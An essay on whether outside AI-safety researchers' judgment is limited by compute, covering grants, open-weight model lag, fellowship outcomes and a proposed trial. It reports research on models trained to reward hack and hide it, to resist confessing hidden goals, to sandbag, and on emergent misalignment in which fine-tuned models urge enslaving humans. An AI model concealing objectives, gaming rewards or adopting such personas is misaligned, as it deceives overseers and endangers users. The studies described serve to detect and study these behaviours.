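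Thinking Machines' suggested research topics include the open question of whether cheap training runs can predict how safety problems such as reward hacking (getting high scores without doing what was intended) will change as training is scaled up. The company asks which trends can be extrapolated and where they break down. The answers would help outside researchers judge how far to trust intuitions they developed on small runs.

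The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a larger scheme called the Alignment Project. In 2025 AISI awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, and it can also provide cloud computing, API credits and an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports total funding of over £27 million for 60 projects, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. The scheme received more than 800 applications, according to Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026), so about one in thirteen succeeded.

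The news site DIGIT reported at launch that the project would offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Split equally among the funded projects, that would be about £83,000 each, enough to rent roughly five H100s for a year. That is plenty for most fine-tuning but nowhere near enough to train a frontier model. Some projects could get much more than an equal share, because others are in fields such as economics and mathematics and may need hardly any compute.

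### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of what outsiders can do to a model beyond prompting requires open weights, so it matters how closely open-weight models resemble the ones inside the labs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

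The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, but averages over longer periods are higher. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete.

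Other tests show a bigger gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity matched closed models from 6 or 7 months earlier. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One explanation is that some developers tune their models to do well on public tests. The open-weight models that safety researchers study may therefore be further behind the frontier than their public benchmark scores suggest.

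Lab staff are further ahead than any of these figures show. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Outsiders measure the gap to the best public model, but lab researchers may already be working with its successor.

Learning a lesson about how models behave a few months late is unlikely to ruin a researcher's intuition. If the lesson stays true for a year, a researcher who learns it three months late can still use it for nine. The loss is greater for lessons that go out of date quickly, and for new kinds of behavior that appear first in the most capable models. Researchers outside the labs can investigate such behavior once it appears in an open-weight model, but by then someone inside a lab has probably had the chance to notice it first.

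Open weights also have the advantage over closed models that nobody can withdraw them. OpenAI shut down its remaining versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in October 2026, and it will remove GPT-5 and o3 on December 11. It gives at least six months' notice for most models, but a researcher may still lose access to a model halfway through a long study. Tinker also drops older models, including Llama 3.3 70B in June 2026, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them on other machines.

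Researchers can't tell from a model's weights alone where a behavior came from. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes such releases from fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose makers also release the data and code. A researcher who wants to trace a bad behavior to particular training documents has to use a fully open model, and these are generally much less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

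### Looking for a hidden objective

If access to a model's internals makes researchers much better at understanding it, outsiders who study closed models are at a serious disadvantage. In a 2025 exercise led by Anthropic, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to reward hack and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to look for it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them succeeded.

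The exercise introduced a technique that doesn't require looking inside the model. Chat models normally write the assistant's side of a conversation, but an investigator can make them write the user's next message instead. A model that has learned to withhold information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Marks and colleagues also had the model continue raw text, outside any conversation.

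Three successes out of four show that a skilled team can sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to show how often. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The exercise was also too small to isolate the effect of access. If one team had less access than the others and only one team failed, they would be the same team one time in four even if access made no difference. Teams also differ in skill and luck, and all four examined the same model, so one unusual feature of that model could have helped or hindered them all.

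A proper comparison would need far more people. Suppose teams with the weights succeed 80% of the time and teams without them 40% of the time. Detecting even that huge difference would take about 23 teams of each kind, by the statistical standards used in the earlier calculations. The organizers would also need new participants or a new objective each time, since people who have learned the answer can't search for it again.

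Sheshadri and colleagues got around this problem by replacing the people with an AI agent. They made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

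Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools didn't require access to the model's internals. One, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. Similar tools that had the target model write the user's message, or that wrote part of the model's reply for it, raised the rate to 53% and 52% respectively.

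Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from about 40% to 47%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One such tool, intended to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22% because it produced false confessions that the agent wasted time investigating.

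These results are somewhat reassuring for people without access to weights, although they still need more than a chat window. People running an open-weight model can make it continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, while users of a closed model can do so only if the company's API allows it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which access to inputs and outputs wasn't enough for investigators to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

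The agent's failures are also more informative than its average score. In one case, it investigated a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The agent received evidence from the model's internals that pointed to the format of competitive programming tests, but it then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence fits a hypothesis but hard to think of the right hypothesis, which is what research intuition is supposed to help with. A person with better judgment might have used the same evidence more effectively, so the study may underestimate how useful internal access would be to an experienced researcher.

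### Money, permission and the number of experiments

Lack of money doesn't seriously limit how many experiments an outside researcher can learn from, as long as most of them are on small models. A $5,000 Tinker grant would pay for more than 1,600 rounds of fine-tuning and testing with Qwen3-8B, enough for about eight months at ten careful results a day. The same grant would pay for only 24 rounds with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would last less than three days at that rate, and even $50,000 would last less than five weeks.

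Time costs money too, and in Jaffe and Sherburn's test the experts' pay far exceeded the cost of the chip. An independent researcher who has to take other work may run few experiments even if they are free. A salary would then improve their judgment more than a larger computing grant, because it would give them time to plan experiments and think about the results.

Needing a lab's permission mainly limits which experiments outsiders can run. They can't pay to examine the internals of GPT-6 Astra or to follow an unreleased model through its training. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic or were in its fellowship program, used a "helpful-only" version of Claude to write some of their training conversations. Such models lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and labs don't sell access to them. Outsiders can sometimes fine-tune an open-weight model to remove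 its safeguards and use that instead, but then they are studying a different model.

A researcher who can't run one of these experiments can usually run another, so the mix of experiments changes but the total number needn't fall. Someone outside the labs may get hundreds of results about how finished models respond to prompts and retraining, but none about how a frontier model's behavior develops during training. If experiments do build judgment, the outsider's judgment should be weakest on how behavior develops during frontier training and could be perfectly good on questions about finished models.

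Some access restrictions reduce the number of experiments that outside researchers can run. For example, outside testers who hit a usage cap before a model's release would run more experiments if the companies let them. OpenAI tells grant recipients who reach its usage limits that they can request higher ones. It also tells safety researchers that its usage policies still apply to them and that they can appeal if it suspends their accounts by mistake. How often it mistakenly suspends researchers isn't public, but a suspended researcher can't run experiments on OpenAI's models until the company decides the appeal, even if they have credits left.

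## What do fellowship outcomes show?

Fellowships remove several of these obstacles at once. For a few months, a newcomer gets a stipend, money for compute, and a mentor who has usually run far more experiments. If a shortage of compute were holding back outsiders' judgment, fellows should become noticeably better researchers once they have plenty of it. Fellowships are the closest thing the field has to a trial of this idea, though nobody designed them as one.

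### What fellows can spend

MATS has increased its compute budgets quickly. It offered each fellow $12,000 for the 12-week summer 2026 program, or about $4,300 a month, and $8,000 a month for the ten-week autumn program. For winter 2027, it is offering up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 a month on the others.

Anthropic's fellows have had a budget of this size for longer. In July 2025, Anthropic was already offering about $15,000 a month for compute and other research expenses, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellowship Offers $2,100 Weekly Stipend and $15K Compute Budget* (2025), and it now offers about the same for compute. Fellows who do empirical research in Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, also get a budget of about $15,000 a month, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

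OpenAI's first safety fellowship began on September 14, 2026 and runs until February 5, 2027, so it is too early for results. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship*, OpenAI (2026) promised fellows a mentor, a monthly stipend, API credits and other compute support, but said they would not have access to its internal systems. It expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

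| Program | Length | Compute per month | Stipend per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $4,300 | $5,400 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Up to $16,000 (technical) or $8,000 (other) | $6,400 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | $15,000 | $16,700 |
| Constellation (Astra), 2026 | 5 months | $15,000 (empirical research) | $8,400 |
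| OpenAI, 2026–27 | About 5 months | API credits and other support | Paid monthly |

The increase at MATS matters most to fellows who study large models. By the earlier estimate, a researcher can think properly about roughly 200 results a month. The summer budget would cover that many experiments if each cost no more than $22, and the winter budget would if each cost no more than $80. Someone who retrains Qwen3-8B at $3 a round would stay under both limits. But a round with Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about $210, so a fellow could afford about 20 rounds a month in the summer and will be able to afford up to 76 in the winter.

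Fellows mostly have the same kinds of access to models as other outsiders. Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use open-source models and public APIs. The funding lets fellows run more experiments with these tools, and their mentors may bring experience of experiments that outsiders can't run.

### Why Anthropic's percentages fell

When it announced the pilot, Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows to work for six months from March 2025, and hoped each would be the first or joint first author of a paper. More than 80% of that cohort produced papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic told applicants for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 that over 40% of earlier fellows had received full-time offers.

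The latest figures are lower. Anthropic has now had more than 200 fellows, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work on AI safety. One published project is *TASTE*, the study of how often safety researchers agree about proposals.

Much of the difference between the mid-2025 fellows and later ones may be because later fellows have had less time to publish, rather than because their compute is producing less. Anthropic's count of 200 may include people who were still in the middle of a fellowship, or who had finished but not yet published. If 80% of fellows eventually publish, but 37 of the 200 had started too recently to have published anything, the share who had published so far would be 65%. A cut in compute can't explain the difference, because the monthly budget has stayed at about $15,000 since mid-2025.

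Anthropic's wording also changed. It first counted fellows who had "produced papers" and later those who had "published work". It also first counted people who had received an offer and later those who had joined. If seven out of eight people accepted their offers, an unchanged offer rate of 40% would produce a joining rate of 35%.

The original 80% was an imprecise estimate of how well the program worked. If the first cohort had 15 people and 13 of them produced papers, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 98%. Later fellows also had four months instead of six, a large cut for anyone trying to finish a paper. The program now covers more subjects, too. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks, including economics and policy, where fellows may have less use for compute and different ideas about what to publish.

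Growth could also have lowered the average, because a program with 200 places has to go further down its list of applicants than one with 15. But the number of good applicants may have grown just as fast. Nobody can tell which of these explanations is right unless Anthropic publishes results for each cohort, measured the same length of time after the fellowship.

Even a steady 80% would have been weak evidence about judgment. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. A published paper is decent evidence that a fellow can carry out a project. The fellow must have made many tactical judgments, though a mentor may have corrected the bad ones. The paper is much weaker evidence that the fellow could have found the project on their own.

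### What becomes of MATS alumni

MATS has run for longer, so it has more alumni to follow. In a call for applicants to its summer 2026 program, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. For those who graduated before 2026, MATS now reports 75%. The newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the drop could have the same explanation as Anthropic's.

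In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work, but this includes 29% who were doing it independently. Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post.

Of roughly 157 alumni, 72 answered the survey, and about 56 of those were doing alignment work. People whose careers are going well are probably more willing to fill in a survey about them. The share of all alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. The true share is surely between these extremes, but the survey alone can't narrow it down much.

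A smaller follow-up gives better evidence of what fellows lacked, which seems to have been time. After the main program in winter 2023–24, 36 fellows continued their projects for another four months. Almost all of them told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum during the first ten weeks and were far from publishable results. About 75% eventually published something, counting blog posts and code. They credited the extension with giving them enough time to finish.

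Sixteen of these fellows also described their worries about what to do next. At least 60% mentioned their level of experience, the direction of their career, or competition for jobs. Between 30% and 50% mentioned funding, a category that included the cost of compute. The fellows were describing career worries rather than their research judgment, and sixteen people is a small sample. Still, if compute had been the main obstacle to good research, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

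Five months after the extension, 3 of the 18 people MATS reached had no job. Most fellows had hoped to join an existing safety organization, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and did. These people had spent six months on mentored research, so access to a fellowship evidently wasn't enough on its own. By contrast, more than a third of Anthropic's past fellows now work at Anthropic, perhaps because the company had watched them work or because it was hiring many more people by then.

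| Group | Number of people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programs | 72 replies from about 157 alumni | 78% doing alignment work; 68% had published |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 36 fellows, 18 of them followed up | 75% had published in some form; 17% had no job |
| MATS, graduated before 2025 | Part of a total of over 450 | 80% working in AI safety or security |
| MATS, graduated before 2026 | Part of a total of 631 | 75% working in AI safety or security |
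| Anthropic's first cohort | 10 to 15 planned | Over 80% produced papers |
| Anthropic, all cohorts | Over 200 | Over 65% had published; over 35% of past fellows had joined |
| Constellation (Astra), first cohort | Not stated | Over 80% in full-time AI safety jobs |

### Fellows might have succeeded anyway

These percentages are impressive, but the programs admit strong applicants. MATS accepts about 4–7% of those who apply. People who are admitted have a good chance of finding another way into the field, and some had already started. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done without the program, 24% expected to be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% expected to be doing it with one.

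Measuring what a fellowship adds requires comparing fellows with similar people who didn't get one. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programs, including MATS, Astra and Anthropic's, and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind. Only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their results.

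Some programs ask their alumni what would have happened without the program. In the 2024 survey, 78% of MATS alumni said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened otherwise. But people are poor at judging what would have happened in other circumstances, and answering "possibly" takes little confidence. Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% in the same survey said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway.

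Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to get a better estimate of a fellowship's effect. Programs already score their applicants, and someone who just missed the cutoff is probably about as good as someone who just made it. A researcher could look up how many people in each group were working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. The difference would be an estimate of the fellowship's effect on people near the cutoff. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programs would have to pool their records.

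The method works only if small differences in application scores don't mean much, and some evidence suggests they don't. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, made early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings changed a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two people who turned out best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

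In the discussion of the audit, someone who selects participants for another program objected that such programs exist mainly for their few best people, who are always well above the cutoff. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without a fellowship. Both points seem right. The comparison would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it couldn't show how much the program helps its best participants.

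Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed the cutoff also couldn't isolate the effect of compute. Rejected applicants miss out on the stipend, the mentor, the office and the other fellows as well as the compute. If fellows did better, any of these could be the reason.

### Did their judgment improve?

Jobs and papers are only indirect signs of judgment. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows to rate their own research taste at the start and end of the ten-week program. A score of 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction. A score of 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions on their own. The average rose by 1.35 points, a little less than half the distance between those two scores.

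Fellows reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53 points) and knowledge of the field (1.93 points). One would expect this order if judgment takes longer to learn than facts. But the scales measure different things, so a point on one may not equal a point on another.

It is hard to know how far to trust these numbers. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues that judgments of research potential are unreliable, especially when people judge themselves. Some MATS fellows rated themselves lower at the end than at the start. MATS suggested that they may have discovered how much they didn't know, so their judgment could have improved even as their scores fell. Others may have rated themselves higher because they wanted to believe that ten weeks of hard work had paid off. MATS also had no comparison group of similar people outside the program, who might have improved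 too.

An earlier cohort gave more credit to mentors than to anything else. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reviewed the summer 2023 program, which had 60 fellows, and found that 61% attributed at least half of its value to their mentor. Fellows also rated how much their ability to adjust the direction of their research had improved, giving it 7.0 out of 10, where 10 meant a significant improvement. This score measures the change itself, so it can't be compared with the 1.35-point rise the following winter.

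Other fellows seem to matter about as much as mentors. In the 2024 alumni survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. One alumnus wrote that the most valuable part was quickly absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world. MATS found that the most useful mentors, including several safety researchers at the labs, had more time and experience. These mentors may have been passing on lessons from experiments that their fellows could never have run, much as people who had built working lasers taught other laboratories.

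The answers suggest that, once fellows had whatever compute MATS gave them, they felt they learned most from other people. Compute may still have been important to them, since someone who has enough of it may not think to give it credit.

### What employers say is scarce

Employers have seen many former fellows at work, so they may have a better sense of what the programs fail to teach. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, government bodies and funding organizations, and they mostly discussed technical research. Teichman published the findings in 2026 as a summary of impressions, without counting how many people held each view.

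Teichman calls research taste "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". He means the ability to find promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. This is mostly strategic judgment, and fellows get little practice at it in 12 weeks because they finish only one or two projects.

According to Teichman, the main bottleneck for technical organizations is a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Each of them can supervise only a few juniors well, and more funding doesn't quickly produce more supervisors. Many organizations therefore hire only people who need little supervision, which makes it harder for juniors to get the experience they need to become supervisors. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026, so the shortage could easily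 get worse.

If this is right, many outsiders can't get enough of an experienced person's attention, however much compute they have. It would also help explain why MATS fellows value their mentors so highly. But Teichman asked about hiring, and an employer who already has a cluster will notice a shortage of people first. An independent researcher might have given a different answer. MATS also trains researchers, so it has some incentive to find that organizations need well-trained people.

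Teichman's recommendations do mention compute, but as a way to build engineering skills. Some interviewees wanted fellows to practise on shared clusters and large codebases, as engineers at labs do, so that they would learn to navigate other people's code and coordinate with a team. These skills could help fellows run experiments faster, but choosing which experiments to run is a separate skill.

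Besides safety researchers, labs employ people who build safety measures into the models that customers use. These people have to, for example, make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Teichman reports that nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab, and that labs tend to fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. A larger grant wouldn't help fellows outside the labs develop judgment about such trade-offs.

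Employers rely heavily on the opinions of people who have worked with a candidate, and fellowships let mentors observe one for months. Even so, some interviewees found that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Both can produce a good paper when a mentor chooses the problem and catches mistakes every week, so a count of papers is even less reliable than a mentor's opinion for telling them apart. This is a serious weakness in using publications or job offers as evidence of judgment.

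Other organizations wanted shorter trials, of about four weeks, so they could try out four or five times as many people. That might be long enough to see whether someone works quickly and fits the team. At the time, employers mostly wanted "Iterators", Teichman's term for researchers who can carry out experiments on an established agenda. A fellow could therefore get a job offer mainly for quick, reliable work, without having shown that they could choose a good problem.

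### Compute never changes by itself

The compute budgets for MATS technical fellows in summer 2026 and winter 2027 differ almost fourfold. The winter fellows will also have a larger stipend, different mentors and newer AI models, so even if they do better, nobody will be able to tell how much of the improvement came from compute.

Comparing programs is no easier. Anthropic and Astra offer about the same amount of compute and share some mentors. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic staff on Constellation's list take part through their own companies' fellowships, which Constellation helps to run. When compute budgets do differ, as they do between the technical and policy tracks at MATS, the people and the work differ too.

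A budget is also only a limit, and fellows may spend less than it allows. Someone with $16,000 a month might use $2,000 because they study small models or are still working out what to try. Another fellow might spend all of it on three large runs that their mentor planned. To link compute to learning, a program would have to record how many experiments each fellow ran, what those experiments cost, and who chose them.

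### A trial that would isolate compute

A program could measure the effect of compute by assigning it at random. Each mentor would choose an even number of fellows as usual. A random half of each mentor's fellows would then get $4,000 a month for compute, and the other half would get $16,000. Both halves would have the same stipend, office and mentor. The lower amount is close to what every MATS fellow got in summer 2026, so nobody would be much worse off than fellows who took part a few months earlier.

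Before and after the fellowship, each fellow would predict the results of 100 experiments. The questions could resemble the pairs of ideas that Wen and colleagues used, but with a focus on alignment. Fellowship programs could base many of them on earlier fellows' unpublished experiments. Fellows couldn't look up those results, which would include the failures that published papers leave out. The two sets of questions would need to be equally hard, and half the fellows should get them in the opposite order in case they weren't.

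Fellows would also give a probability with each answer, so that the trial could detect overconfidence. A standard score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a lower average being better. Someone who gives an idea a 70% chance of winning gets 0.09 if it wins and 0.49 if it loses. Extra compute might make fellows more confident without making them more accurate, which would show up in these scores.

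The number of fellows needed depends on how large an effect the organizers want to detect. Suppose, as before, that researchers' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 60%. On 100 questions, luck adds about 4.9 points, so measured scores vary by about 7. Each fellow's score at the start partly predicts their score at the end, which reduces the unexplained variation to about 6 points. With the same statistical standards as in the earlier calculations, the number needed in each half is:

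n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² ÷ d²

Here *d* is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, that the larger budget produces.

| Gain from the larger budget | Fellows in each half | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 23 | 46 |
| 3 points | 63 | 126 |
| 2 points | 142 | 284 |

A gain of about 2 points from extra experiments seems a reasonable guess. The earlier correlation of 0.37 between practice and performance would imply 1.85 points for one extra standard deviation of practice, though the true effect could well be smaller. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS mentions cohorts of more than 100 fellows, and MATS now runs three programs a year. A trial with 284 people would therefore take about a year, or longer if only technical fellows took part. A result of no difference would still rule out an average gain or loss of more than about 1.4 points.

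The trial could save money. Compute for 284 fellows would cost about $7.8 million at an average of $10,000 a month for 12 weeks, compared with $12.5 million if all of them received the higher amount. The tests would take each fellow about 30 hours at nine minutes a question, or about 6% of a full-time 12-week program. That would leave fellows noticeably less time to finish a paper, though making 200 predictions and seeing the answers afterwards might be good practice.

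Fellows in a shared office would talk to one another, and those with little compute would learn from their neighbors' larger experiments. This would shrink the difference between the two groups, so a small difference might mean that fellows learned well from each other's experiments, not that experiments teach little. Mentors might also spend more time with fellows who had less compute. The organizers couldn't prevent either problem, but they could log meetings and ask fellows whose results they had studied. They should also publish their analysis plan before the trial begins.

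Kidd has objected to randomly choosing which applicants MATS admits. He argues that mentors are volunteers who want to pick the best people, and that a weaker cohort could do real damage when AI systems may be only a few years from human-level ability. These objections apply much less to a trial that randomly assigns compute budgets, because it would admit the same people and leave them with the mentors who chose them. Some mentors might still refuse to take part if their favorite project needed the larger budget. The organizers could let them exempt such projects before budgets are assigned.

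Twelve weeks may not be long enough for judgment to improve measurably. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of the fellows who apply for one receive it. Keeping the same compute budgets during the extension and testing the fellows again at the end would give the effect more time to appear. But some fellows would not stay for the extension, and if more of them were from the half with less compute, the comparison would no longer be fair.

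Prediction tests would measure tactical judgment, but strategic judgment would still be hard to measure. The organizers could ask each fellow to propose a project at the end of the fellowship and have senior researchers rank the proposals without knowing anyone's budget. But the low agreement that Baig and colleagues found suggests that such rankings would be a poor measure. The organizers would learn more, though much more slowly, by recording which fellows were leading their own projects two or three years later and how those projects turned out.

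The same trial could also test an alternative that costs no money, by randomly assigning the fellows a second time. Half of the fellows at each budget would write down a prediction before every experiment and hold a post-mortem afterwards, as Nanda recommends, and the others would work as they normally do. The organizers could then estimate the effects of both the habit and compute with the same 284 people, as long as neither effect depended much on the other. Since the habit takes only time, it would be useful to know whether it improves judgment as much as an extra $12,000 a month of compute.

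## What has been found on small budgets, and what does a lab add?

Nobody has run a trial like that, so the best clue to researchers' judgment is the work they produce. An important result usually takes good judgment and enough compute to act on it. When a researcher gets one on a small budget, judgment or luck probably explains more of the result. Two widely discussed alignment findings of 2025, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, needed little compute, and the same small nonprofit contributed to both.

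### An accident with insecure code

Owain Evans moved from Oxford to Berkeley in 2022 to start the nonprofit Truthful AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the group came across emergent misalignment while studying whether language models can describe themselves. The researchers first trained models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. When they asked one to describe how it made decisions, it answered "bold" and "risk-seeking", although words like "risk" never appeared in the training data.

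Jan Betley and colleagues then tried insecure code, meaning programs with flaws that hackers could exploit. They collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for a program and the assistant supplies a flawed one without mentioning the flaw. They trained GPT-4o on these and asked it to rate the security of its own code and its own alignment. It gave its code 15 out of 100, consistent with its training, and its alignment 40.

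Evans recalls thinking that the model might be misaligned and that they should look into it. Betley told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, and it gave misaligned answers only when the researchers asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. Those answers included suggestions to take expired medication and statements that AI should enslave humans. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

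In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans describes two control experiments. When the researchers removed the flaws from the code, the misalignment went away. It also mostly went away when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them for a computer security class. So the misalignment depended on the assistant slipping flaws into code for someone who didn't want them.

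The team doesn't seem to have published what the project cost. By the earlier estimate, a similar run on GPT-4.1 would cost about $150. A hundred runs, to allow for different models, control experiments and repeats, would cost about $15,000, which is one month's compute budget for an Anthropic fellow. The hard part was thinking to ask a coding model about its wishes. Noticing the effect after that would have added almost nothing to the cost, because at a rate of 5.9%, fifty varied questions would give about a 95% chance of at least one malicious answer.

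That took the kind of intuition that makes a researcher suspicious of a result, and the group seems to have acquired it by running earlier experiments, though those were cheap too. Its previous project had shown that a model's description of itself could be informative, so an alignment rating of 40 looked worth pursuing.

The group later made a second discovery by accident. It trained a model on about 200 examples of bird names that have been out of use since the nineteenth century, and the model began to answer as if it were still that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The effect appears in only some models. The two accidents could have come from a habit of following up odd answers, or just from the number of odd models the group trains. Either explanation is a reason to run many small experiments.

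By then the group could also produce surprising results on purpose. Its researchers suspected that harmless data might have a similar effect, so they wrote 90 innocuous facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music, and trained a model to state them as facts about itself. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views. Evans says they had to adjust the setup to get this to work. Still, the group had found one strange kind of generalization by accident and was now guessing where to find another, as one would expect if its judgment were improving.

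### Could researchers have predicted it?

Before publishing the insecure-code result, Evans's team surveyed researchers who didn't know the outcome, describing the experiment and asking them to predict what happened. The researchers did not expect what the team had found. After publication, many people on Twitter called the result obvious. *on emergent misalignment*, a commentary on the result, quotes Evans pointing one of them to the survey, and argues that most of them were misremembering what they had believed. The survey served the same purpose as the written predictions that Nanda recommends.

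The survey is a weak test of researchers' judgment in general. Evans calls it a "little survey", and the team ran it because the result had already surprised them. If they had asked about every experiment they ran that year, respondents might have predicted most of the results correctly. The survey also can't distinguish the discoverers from everyone else, because the discoverers hadn't predicted the result either. They were better than others at deciding what to do after seeing a strange result, a skill that a prediction test would miss.

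### What held up

Other researchers soon reproduced emergent misalignment. A group at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, and got malicious answers about 40% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment in every model and subject it covers, at rates of about 17% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers traced the effect to a "misaligned persona", a character the model had learned to imitate from its original training text. They also found that further training could reverse the misalignment.

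That reversal may be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model did much better on the standard questions, but it still sometimes gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original code. Evans reports that inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behavior, also helps a lot but can leave some misalignment in contexts like the original training data.

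*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a follow-up study, at first found that a handful of good examples realigned a misaligned model almost immediately. This turned out to be largely because the good and bad examples differed in length, and the quick recovery disappeared once the lengths were evened out. Finding the mistake took a better comparison, which needed very little compute, and a larger model or a longer run would not have exposed it.

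*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) criticizes the usual way of measuring the effect, which is to report a single misalignment rate. That rate depends on who or what judges the answers, and it can count a model as malicious when it has only become less capable. Two models with similar rates can also misbehave in quite different ways. The basic finding has survived, but researchers should be cautious about comparing percentages from different studies.

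### Owls in the numbers

Companies often train a small, cheap model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. If the larger model has a bad habit, the obvious precaution is to delete any output that shows it. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can fail, because a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called the effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which goes like this for a preference for owls:

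1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of short lists of numbers, and remove any numbers that people might associate with owls.
3. Train a "student" model, which starts out identical to the original teacher, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student about animals.

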